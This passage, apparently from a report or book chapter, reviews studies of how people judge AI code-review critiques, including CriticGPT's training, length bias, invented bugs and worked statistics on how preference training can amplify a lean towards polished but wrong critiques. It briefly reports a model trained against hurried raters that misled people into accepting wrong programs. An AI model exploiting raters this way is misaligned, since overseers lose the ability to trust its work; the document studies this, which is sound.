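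Raters also struggle to be fair when the work under review is their own. After controlling for review length and quality, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it. The effect on developers is probably smaller, because a rejected paper is a bigger setback than a review comment, but a critique that finds a serious bug is still bad news for whoever wrote the code.

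Ratings of reviews depend on more than presentation. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which researchers wrote a fake medical manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it, and asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had found.

In the closest experiment on code, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues varied how much an AI explained its recommendations. They paid 34 people with programming experience, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine real changes to Python programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Sometimes participants saw only the recommendation, sometimes also its reasons, and sometimes a further explanation attached to particular lines.

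| What participants saw | Followed the recommendation | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and line-by-line explanation | 77% | 3.99 |

Participants said they trusted the fullest version most, but they followed the middle one most often. The only statistically clear differences are that people followed the recommendation more when it came with reasons, and that they trusted the full version more than the bare recommendation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the longest explanations gave people more to disagree with. Such disagreement may be healthy in general, but here it led people to wrong decisions, since every recommendation matched what the project had actually decided.

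Reasons are part of a review's substance and give the reader something to check, so this experiment isn't a test of style. A fault in the random assignment also paired some code changes with some formats too often. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether an explanation helps people notice a bad recommendation or merely persuades them to follow it. Gao and colleagues propose adding flawed recommendations to find out.

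Participants gave readability as the reason for their decisions most often, followed by correctness. When they overruled the AI, however, they usually cited correctness.

### Rating correctness separately

Researchers can also ask more specific questions without changing how the reviews are presented. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of published papers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

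On average, 86.2% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were correct, compared with 92.3% for the human reviewer whom the scientists considered best on each paper. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms got top marks on all three questions, compared with 48.2% for the best human, mainly because its correct criticisms were more often important. Part of that lead may come from limiting each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers had no limit and would lower their average by also listing typos.

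When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human 48.6% of the time. This makes the two look about equal, even though the AI was wrong nearly twice as often.

### Reviews of code with planted issues

Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues across the Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a maze generator and a stopwatch. They based the mix of issues on counts by Mäntylä and Lassenius, so only about 14 were functional defects. The results are mostly about maintainability issues.

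Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, wrote the 72 reviews in the analysis. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a GPT-4 draft, which they could edit, cut or extend. For the rest, the researchers imitated a future tool that finds every issue. They wrote a draft that named every planted issue and nothing else, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

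| | No draft | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviews that started from GPT-4's draft were much longer and reported about four more issues, but they included no more of the planted ones. GPT-4's drafts contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few of the others. One bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

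The experiment is too small to show that the draft made no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from GPT-4's draft multiplied the odds of finding a planted issue by almost exactly 1. The 95% interval around that figure is

exp(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) = 0.50 to 1.98

where −0.004 is the model's estimate and 0.351 its standard error. If a developer working alone finds an issue half the time, one with a draft might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. GPT-4's draft could have helped or harmed quite a lot without this experiment detecting it. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance.

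### What it means to keep a comment

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, and conclude that the developers considered most of the points valid. The means in the table give a lower figure of about 81% (7.1 of 8.8 points kept). The 89% is probably an average of each review's percentage, which gives a review with two points as much weight as one with fourteen.

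Both figures are high, perhaps partly because of the set-up. The draft's comments were already in the review, so developers could accept a comment by doing nothing but had to delete it to reject it. In the trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers had to choose to publish a draft, and they published only about 8%. Those reviewers were also working on real code in front of colleagues, so the default can't explain the whole gap. But human judgments of critiques probably depend partly on which choice takes effort.

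The developers showed some discernment. They kept nearly all the points in the complete drafts, which were all true, and dropped between a tenth and a fifth of GPT-4's. Tufano and colleagues didn't count how many of the points the developers kept were false, so it is unclear how well they filtered them.

Many of the points they kept were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated each issue from 1 (the author can ignore it) to 3 (the author must fix it before merging). Planted issues averaged 2.2, extra issues that people found without a draft averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. In one low-rated comment, GPT-4 praised a function's logic and suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already clear. Critique B of `page_count` is similar.

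The two raters agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.315), although they gave opposite ratings to just 5% of the issues. Kappa can be low when most ratings are alike, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, where scientists agreed on 85.8% of their judgments about correctness but had a kappa of only 0.28. Still, the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is too small to mean much when the two raters often differed by a point. The planted issues' lead is clearer, but ChatGPT had polished the text describing them, so style may have affected those ratings.

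### How a draft narrows attention

Developers who started from a draft mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. The 24 reviews written without a draft covered 484 different lines in total, while the 24 that started from GPT-4's drafts covered 371. A typical review covered about as many lines in both groups, but the total was lower with drafts because developers who had the same draft covered the same lines.

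Some of this overlap is automatic, because two people who keep the same comment also comment on the same line. The overlap still matters when a team relies on several reviewers to catch what each one misses. Suppose a program has 100 issues and a developer working alone finds 50. Two such developers would find 75 together if what one notices doesn't depend on what the other notices. If both instead start from a draft that lists 42 issues, and each finds eight of the remaining 58, they would find about 57 together. Real reviewers tend to notice the same easy issues, so the actual loss would be smaller.

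An earlier experiment suggests that seeing someone else's comment needn't distract a reviewer. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment about one bug. Those developers were no less likely than the others to find a bug of a different type. Those whose comment concerned a missing check for null (absent) values, which reviewers seldom look for, were more likely to find another bug of the same type.

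These results are compatible. A reviewer who sees a single comment learns that a colleague has noticed something, but still has to do the rest of the review. A draft with nine points looks like a finished review, so the reviewer may only check those points.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, in which ten developers each reviewed two of the company's real pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant began one review with its own summary and list of concerns, and only answered questions in the other. One developer worried that the assistant's suggestions could influence their review: "I might get a bit colored by getting the improvements from the LLM".

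The developers generally preferred the AI to go first, especially when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar, though some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. Both versions used the AI, so this preference doesn't show that they would choose its review over a colleague's. They mostly valued the quick overview, but some had trouble telling important findings from minor ones in its longer summaries. One developer guessed that such a tool might cut the issues a team misses from ten to two, but the researchers planted no bugs and didn't measure this.

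Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and consult the AI afterwards. A developer at WirelessCar similarly suggested looking for issues alone, then asking the assistant whether there were any more. The order could matter for raters too. A rater who reads critique B before looking at `page_count` starts by thinking about names and type hints, and may never test what happens with 20 items. Asking raters to look for bugs first would take longer, but they would have their own findings to compare with the critique.

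### Results that may outlast the models

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o4-mini are all obsolete, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well AI reviews code now. That includes GPT-4's 42% of planted issues, the bug with hexadecimal numbers and GPT-3.5 Turbo's place in the ranking. A current model would probably write better reviews and might deserve to rank first.

The findings about the judges may hold longer than the findings about the models. Fluent prose could sway Heumüller and Ortmeier's judges whichever model wrote it, and newer models write at least as fluently. Padding raised the scores in the NeurIPS experiment, which involved no AI. The complete drafts in Tufano and colleagues' experiment didn't depend on GPT-4's ability to find bugs, because the researchers had supplied the findings. Developers kept those findings but still had to check them against the code, and there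 was no sign that they finished sooner.

The narrowing of attention could become less harmful as models improve, because a draft review that lists nearly every bug leaves little for a distracted reviewer to miss. But newer models can still direct reviewers to the wrong problem. In one test in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Claude reviewed a function that used the wrong method to interpolate (estimate values between known points). In all five runs, it declared the function correct but raised a concern about whether the data were sorted, which would have led a reviewer who started from that draft to check the sorting instead of the interpolation method.

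In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. Some reviewers avoided letting an AI post comments on its own, or left a note saying that they had personally reviewed the code.

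## The CriticGPT ratings: preference and bug detection on the same critiques

Heumüller and Ortmeier had judges rank reviews of code without establishing which bugs the code contained, while Tufano and colleagues planted bugs but didn't have anyone rank the reviews. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues measured both preference and bug detection on the same critiques. Their raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, and CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs. The published results don't establish that raters preferred its critiques because it caught the bugs.

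CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model and long obsolete. Trębacz and colleagues, who built its successor, say it was unsuitable for real projects. The ratings are still worth studying because they show how people judge critiques.

### The rating form

The raters were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' Python experience by their own account. They saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them, and answered six questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7:

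- Did the critique point out a particular bug, which the form described?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other three?

The first question measures critique-bug inclusion. On the first four questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so the score mainly reflects the rater's confidence. A critique with one invented bug and a critique with six can both get a 7 for invented bugs.

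McAleese and colleagues told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, so the overall scores partly reflect those instructions. Raters also had a description of the known bug when they compared critiques. With such a description for `page_count`, they would probably prefer critique A to critique B, but a rater who had to find the bug unaided might well choose B. Preference was therefore unusually likely to track bug detection in this study.

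### Planted bugs and bugs people had already caught

All the code came from ChatGPT's answers to real requests. For the first test set, contractors edited the answers to add subtle bugs. In one example, a function should create several separate empty lists, but the contractor changed it to repeat a single list, so anything added to one list appears in all of them. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. One critique shown with this example complains only that the function's name is not very descriptive.

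Contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were more natural but less severe on average. They were also easier for people to find, as expected, since a person had already found each one.

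Both sets are biased samples of bugs. The check on planted bugs removed some that AI critics find easily, which slightly disadvantaged the models. The second set leaves out every bug the earlier rater overlooked, which favours the human reviewers.

Those reviewers came from the same pool as the raters. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, could run the code and look things up, and declined only 4% of the tasks. Nobody rated their own critique in the tests. This mattered because contractors who rated their own bug descriptions while producing training data usually scored them higher than independent raters did.

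### What the raters preferred

When the code had planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the human results, from most to least important: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

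The models' lead was smaller on bugs that people had already caught. The last column converts each win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, into a gap in Elo points, a rating scale also used in chess.

| Comparison on bugs people had caught | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% | 91 |
| Human reviewer with CriticGPT against a human reviewer alone | 60.4% | 73 |
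| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 90 |

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Solving for the gap gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A win rate of 62.8% corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.628/0.372), or about 91 points. A win rate of 80%, which the models exceeded on planted bugs, corresponds to about 241 points.

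The published interval around the 62.8% runs from 60.5% to 65.1%, but it is labeled a 69% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%. If the label is right, a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. CriticGPT's lead over the human reviewers is therefore real, but its size is less certain than it looks from the published range.

CriticGPT led both ChatGPT and the human reviewers by about 90 points on these bugs, so the two must have been roughly level. On planted bugs, raters had clearly preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the human reviewers'. The models did worse against the human reviewers where the bugs were easier for people to find, as one would expect if raters prefer critiques that find more bugs. But the two sets of bugs also differ in other ways, and CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs.

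The 60.4% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique. It doesn't measure bug detection, but it has since been reported as a measure of performance. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, says that people with its help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". heise online's news report *CriticGPT* changed this to people performing 60 percent better.

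### Invented bugs and the human-model team

The models' critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than the human ones, though CriticGPT's did so less often than ChatGPT's. One published CriticGPT critique contains both a good finding and a poor one. The code under review should open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`, but it checks only whether the file's path starts with those characters, so a directory called `/safedir2` would also pass. The critique identifies this bug, but it also lists as a problem that the code opens files for reading only, although the request never mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates the severity of the other issues in this sample.

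Some reviewers started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted some of its comments and left others unchanged, and less often added their own. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the models alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than unaided reviewers, and their rate of nitpicks also fell between the two.

There is no sign that raters gave a large reward for removing invented bugs. If they had punished invented bugs heavily, the teams should have been more popular than CriticGPT alone. The teams beat unaided reviewers 60.4% of the time, while CriticGPT alone beat unaided reviewers 62.8% of the time. This difference is small enough to be chance, so the teams may really have had a slight lead.

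OpenAI, however, attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though no published test separates this effect from CriticGPT's other advantages. Raters can penalise an invented bug only if they recognise it as one, and McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check a critique's more obscure claims.

### Where raters agreed

Raters agreed most about whether a critique named the known bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a bug. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Low agreement about nitpicks is unsurprising because people differ about what is trivial. But whether a reported bug exists is usually a question of fact, so when two raters confidently disagree about it, one of them is wrong.

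The researchers also checked how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair, breaking ties at random. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers without a description of a known bug. They agreed more often on code with a known bug, especially a planted one.

McAleese and colleagues conclude that a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete to judge by. That is plausible, but the comparisons also used different code. Answers with bugs that people had caught were included only if someone had described the problem well, while the ordinary answers weren't filtered this way. Clearer bugs might have produced more agreement even if raters hadn't seen the descriptions. Showing the description to only half of the raters of the same code would test whether it increases agreement.

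Experts can disagree even when the defect is known. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers labeled 60 AI review comments, and agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

Agreement also doesn't prove that raters are rewarding the right thing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that raters can agree because they respond to the same surface features. If every rater always chose the longer critique, they would agree perfectly. This is less of a worry for critique-bug inclusion, because raters can compare the critique with a written description of the bug.

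### How much longer the models' critiques were

The models may have done well with raters because their critiques were longer. McAleese and colleagues report critique lengths for the training data, not the tests. On code with planted bugs (labelled "tampered"), model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and human ones 126. On unmodified code, model critiques averaged 226 tokens, and there were no human ones.

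The human critiques in that row also seem to differ in kind from those in the tests. Dividing total tokens by average length gives about 7,300 pieces of code, 7,300 human critiques and 22,000 model critiques, or one human critique and three model critiques for each piece of code. This matches the training setup, in which the contractor who had planted a bug ranked three model critiques alongside their own description of it. The 126 tokens are therefore almost certainly the average length of those descriptions. Someone who already knows the bug can describe it briefly, whereas the reviewers in the tests had to search for it and may have written more.

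So the models' critiques were probably longer in the tests too, but not necessarily two and a half times as long. McAleese and colleagues say that reviewers without AI help generally made fewer comments, and they give short reviews as the first reason people caught fewer bugs.

More comments give a critique more chances both to name the known bug and to say something false. If each comment independently has probability c of naming the bug and probability q of being invented, then for a critique with n comments

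P(names the known bug) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

P(contains an invented bug) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each comment has a 30% chance of naming the bug (c) and a 10% chance of inventing one (q), a critique with two comments names the bug 51% of the time and contains an invented bug 19% of the time. With four comments, the figures are 76% and 34%. A critic can therefore look both better at finding bugs and more prone to inventing them just because it writes more comments of the same quality.

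McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed the length of CriticGPT's critiques. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose among them using a formula with an adjustable bonus for each extra comment. The settings they tried gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and most of the published results use four. Critiques with more comments were more comprehensive but made more false or trivial claims. The researchers say they don't know which balance would most help people who grade code.

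Bugs caught by writing a longer critique still count as bugs caught, but length makes the raters' preference harder to explain. Raters may reward length for its own sake, as raters did with the padded peer reviews in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues. The instruction to favour concise critiques should have reduced this effect among OpenAI's raters, but the researchers report no results from the concision question, so it is unclear whether raters followed the instruction.

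### From "preferred" to "finds bugs"

The models' critiques could have won because they found the bugs or because raters liked something else about them. The totals can't show which, as an invented example illustrates. In 100 pairs of critiques, each with one by a model and one by a person, the model's critique identifies the known bug in 80 pairs and the person's does in 40.

The first group of raters always prefers a critique that names the bug to one that doesn't, and usually chooses the model's critique when both or neither name it. The second group ignores the bug but likes long critiques, and chooses the model's critique 80% of the time, regardless of which critiques name the bug.

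| Who names the bug | Pairs | Model wins with the first group | Model wins with the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Only the person | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Both or neither | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both groups give the model an 80% win rate. In 60 pairs, only one critique names the bug, and even the second group chooses that critique in 42 of them, because the model happens to both write longer critiques and find more bugs. So a simple correlation between preference and bug-finding would be positive even for raters who never thought about the bug.

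Pairs in which only the human critique names the bug are informative. The first group always chooses that critique, and the second chooses it in two cases out of ten. Pairs of critiques by the same critic and of about the same length would also be informative.

McAleese and colleagues had the scores for such a comparison, because raters answered both questions about every critique. But they report preference and critique-bug inclusion only as separate averages for each critic. The study's most important omission is a critique-by-critique correlation between the two, or a breakdown like this one.

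The averages offer some support for the idea that raters prefer critiques that find more bugs. On planted bugs, raters preferred a version of CriticGPT to ChatGPT across a wide range of model sizes, and that version also missed fewer bugs. The bugs probably influenced the preference, especially since the form had just described them. But the training that improved bug detection could also have improved other qualities of the critiques.

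A correlation taken from this form would probably overstate the link anyway. Yang and colleagues describe the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences their ratings of its separate qualities. A rater who likes a critique may give it the benefit of the doubt when it only half describes the bug. To avoid this, one person could judge whether the critique names the bug and another could choose between the critiques.

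### Evidence from outside the study

Studies in other fields come closer to providing the missing number, but their results conflict. In the medical study with the deliberately flawed manuscript, Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many of the flaws as those rated poorly. This is encouraging, though the editors were rating reviewers rather than choosing between two reviews.

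*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the opposite for answers to clinical cases. Answers that won side-by-side comparisons tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria, and they were longer than the losing answers. A dangerous mistake in a medical answer is more like an invented bug than a missed one, but the result shows that preference and correctness can be negatively correlated.

There is also a good argument for asking people which of two things they prefer. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal documents deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores on a detailed list of criteria, and took less than half as long. Lawyers may find it easier to recognise good work than to break it down into criteria. The argument is weaker for code with a known bug, because reviewers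 can be asked directly whether the critique names it.

Pereira and colleagues had language models, not people, score the same AI code review comments for usefulness and for finding known bugs. They used 174 pull requests, each with one known bug. A comment counted as useful if it named that bug or made another valid suggestion. For Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% of comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini revised their own reviews, each found about a third of the bugs, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

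Usefulness in this sense is not the same as preference. A comment about a real bug outside the known defects counts only as a valid suggestion, so a tool can score highly on usefulness and poorly on the known defects while still finding some bugs. Having a model revise its review raised both scores for all four models the researchers tested, so the two measures aren't always at odds.

Critique-bug inclusion does not measure whether a critique invents bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which discusses CriticGPT, reports a false-positive rate with every figure for the share of errors found.

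### Whether critiques helped people judge code

McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques help people decide if code is correct, which neither preference nor critique-bug inclusion shows. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Some had an AI critique of each solution, and others had none.

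Contractors with critiques were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant and could easily be chance. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for a critic to help.

This experiment shows that a critic similar to one that did well with raters elsewhere may help little on harder code. It doesn't show that people prefer unhelpful critiques, because the researchers report no preference ratings for the critiques in this experiment. The critic was an early version of about GPT-4's size, without the search procedure that produced longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it was also at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to get a correct one for each problem, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

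In another experiment, critiques did change people's judgments. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

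Some of that difference probably comes from real errors that the first contractor missed. But the experiment used only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so they were likely to be worse than average before anyone read the critiques. A convincing description of an invented problem could also lower a rating, and this experiment had no independent answer key like the one for the competition problems.

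Later critics have more computing power and better tools. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, which helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and the code's authors had confirmed. Because an AI had already found these problems, they may be easier to catch than the bugs in the competition solutions. Reducing the reviewer's computing power hurt its results more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

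## What training on preferences teaches a critic

CriticGPT's direct predecessor learned mostly by imitating critiques that paid labellers wrote. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to find faults in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

Labellers also marked model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful, and the models learned to predict those verdicts. The researchers used the predicted chance of a "helpful" verdict much like a reward model's score, drawing several critiques and keeping the one that scored highest. A model seemed to improve its summaries more when it revised them using critiques chosen this way than when it revised them without a critique, though the results were noisy. Critiques drawn without selection showed no such advantage.

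The study also used an early version of the planted bug, in which some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded the critique that would expose it. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques by the model. This help barely changed the share of invalid critiques. The labellers who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones.

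All this assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, but the study gives that assumption little support. Labellers who compared critiques agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than labellers who compared summaries. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Their models were unlikely to exploit this because a model trained by imitation seldom writes a critique that no labeller would have written, but reinforcement learning removes that limit.

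### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues kept the training close to ChatGPT's, with an extra step at the start:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to plant subtle bugs, and describes each one.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered code. The same contractor rates three of them, along with their own description of the bug.
3. RLHF then takes its usual course: a reward model learns the contractors' overall rankings, and the critic trains against its scores.
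4. When the finished critic reviews code, a search procedure picks the best of many candidate critiques.

The reward model learned only the overall ranking, not the separate ratings of critique-bug inclusion. Naming the bug therefore increased a critique's reward only to the extent that it raised its overall ranking. The reward model also trained on as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed, so it may have learned what people prefer in chat answers.

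Training on preferences helped the critic find planted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a critic without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few of them. McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT, without the search, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. On bugs that people had already caught, CriticGPT found more of the problems, and a larger share of its claims were sound.

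The reward model's score also helped predict real problems. Among the ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", those whose critiques scored highly were more likely to contain a problem, and those critiques invented fewer problems. Most of these answers weren't about code, so the reward model wasn't just recognising the kinds of bug that contractors plant.

### Why plant bugs at all

OpenAI had plenty of real ChatGPT answers and could simply have asked contractors to compare critiques of those. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against relying on them:

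- Style affects which critique people prefer, so preferences can make a critic look better than it is.
- Contractors may be unable to check a critique's more obscure claims.
- They may not notice an important problem that every critique missed.
- Many answers have no severe problem, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding one.

Planting a bug in the code helps with all four. The code then contains a fault, and the rater knows what it is. Contractors also had to look for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, so a comparison is more likely to include both a critique that found the bug and one that didn't. If every critique names the bug, the ranking can depend only on other differences between them.

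Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that people had caught. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less without a known bug, and that their noisier preferences produced a worse reward model.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. The published token counts imply about 5,700 pieces of unmodified code and 7,300 with planted bugs, so leaving out the planted bugs may also have removed more than half of the training data. The researchers don't say whether they replaced that data. They also used GPT-4 instead of human raters to test these critics. Even careful raters might have taught the critic less, because many of the unmodified pieces had no serious bug to find.

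### When raters can't check the bug

An invented example shows how much can depend on checking. Raters compare the two critiques of `page_count`: A, which names the bug, and B, which gives polished advice about names and types. A rater who can verify the bug prefers A 90% of the time. A rater who can't verify it prefers A only 30% of the time, because B reads well and A might be wrong. If a fraction v of raters can verify the bug, then

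P(A preferred to B) = 0.9v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.6v

A wins more than half of the comparisons only if v is above one third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits the choices is

r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that A wins. The last column below gives the chance that two raters picked at random make the same choice, which is P² + (1 − P)².

| Raters who can verify the bug | A wins | Reward gap, A minus B | Two raters agree |
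|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 | 58% |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | 51% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 66% | +0.66 | 55% |
| All | 90% | +2.20 | 82% |

When 20% of raters can verify the bug, training favours B. More comparisons from the same kind of rater would only make the estimate of −0.32 more precise, whereas giving raters a written description of the bug raises v, the share who can verify it.

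McAleese and colleagues' explanation is noise, a milder problem than the one in the example. Suppose raters who can't verify the bug choose at random instead of leaning towards B. Then A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4v, which is above one half as long as anyone can check. At v = 0.2 the reward gap is +0.32, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. Collecting more comparisons can overcome this noise, but not a shared lean towards polish. The number needed is still large, since telling a 58% win rate from 50% takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons as telling 90% from 50%.

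Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two problems. In the table, raters agree more often when nobody can verify the bug than when a fifth of them can, because the few who can verify it disagree with a majority that prefers the wrong critique. The lower agreement OpenAI found on unmodified code could therefore come from raters guessing, or from a minority who could see the bug disagreeing with a majority who couldn't.

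### How training enlarges a small preference

A critic doesn't simply reproduce the raters' split. Reinforcement learning for language models usually balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model. The best solution to that trade-off, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis, implies for any two critiques

(A : B after training) = (A : B before training) × exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

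Here A : B is the ratio of how often the critic writes each critique, and β sets how strongly training keeps the critic close to its starting point.

Suppose the untrained critic writes A and B equally often, and the reward gap is −0.32. With β = 1, the trained critic writes A 42% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 4% of the time, so a mild preference among raters, 58 to 42, can nearly eliminate the critique that found the bug. When raters can check and the gap is +2.20, a critic trained with β = 0.1 would almost never write B.

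Wen and colleagues trained a model using a stand-in for hurried raters, and such raters accepted more of its wrong programs. When models trained on actual correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often.

### A bonus for every comment

After reinforcement learning, a larger share of CriticGPT's claims were correct, but it reported fewer problems and could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that people had caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower comprehensiveness partly to this caution and partly to CriticGPT being trained with less computing power.

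The search was their way of getting more comments out of it. CriticGPT writes each comment under a quotation from the code, so the program can force another comment by starting a new quotation. It draws four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward, forces a new quotation on each of those, and draws four more from each. After four rounds it has 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidates, and it picks the one with the highest value of

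reward score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose a short critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.5, while a long one has five comments and a score of 0.9.

| Bonus per comment | Short critique | Long critique | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Short |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Short |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Long |

The long critique's three extra comments lower the reward by 0.2 each on average, so it scores higher overall once the bonus per comment exceeds 0.2. An invented bug earns the same bonus as a real one, so only the reward score can keep invented bugs out, and only if the reward model has learned to penalize each one by more than the bonus.

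McAleese and colleagues also ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model to choose among the candidates. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never as accurate as CriticGPT's, so choosing the best attempts from a model not trained as a critic evidently could not replace that training.

The settings also show that CriticGPT became terser with preference training. The researchers set the bonus so that the chosen critiques fell at the same four points in each model's range of lengths. These critiques had two to five comments for CriticGPT and four to seven for ChatGPT. OpenAI had told its raters to favour concise critiques and given them a known bug to look for, and either could explain the change.

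### What CriticGPT stopped reporting

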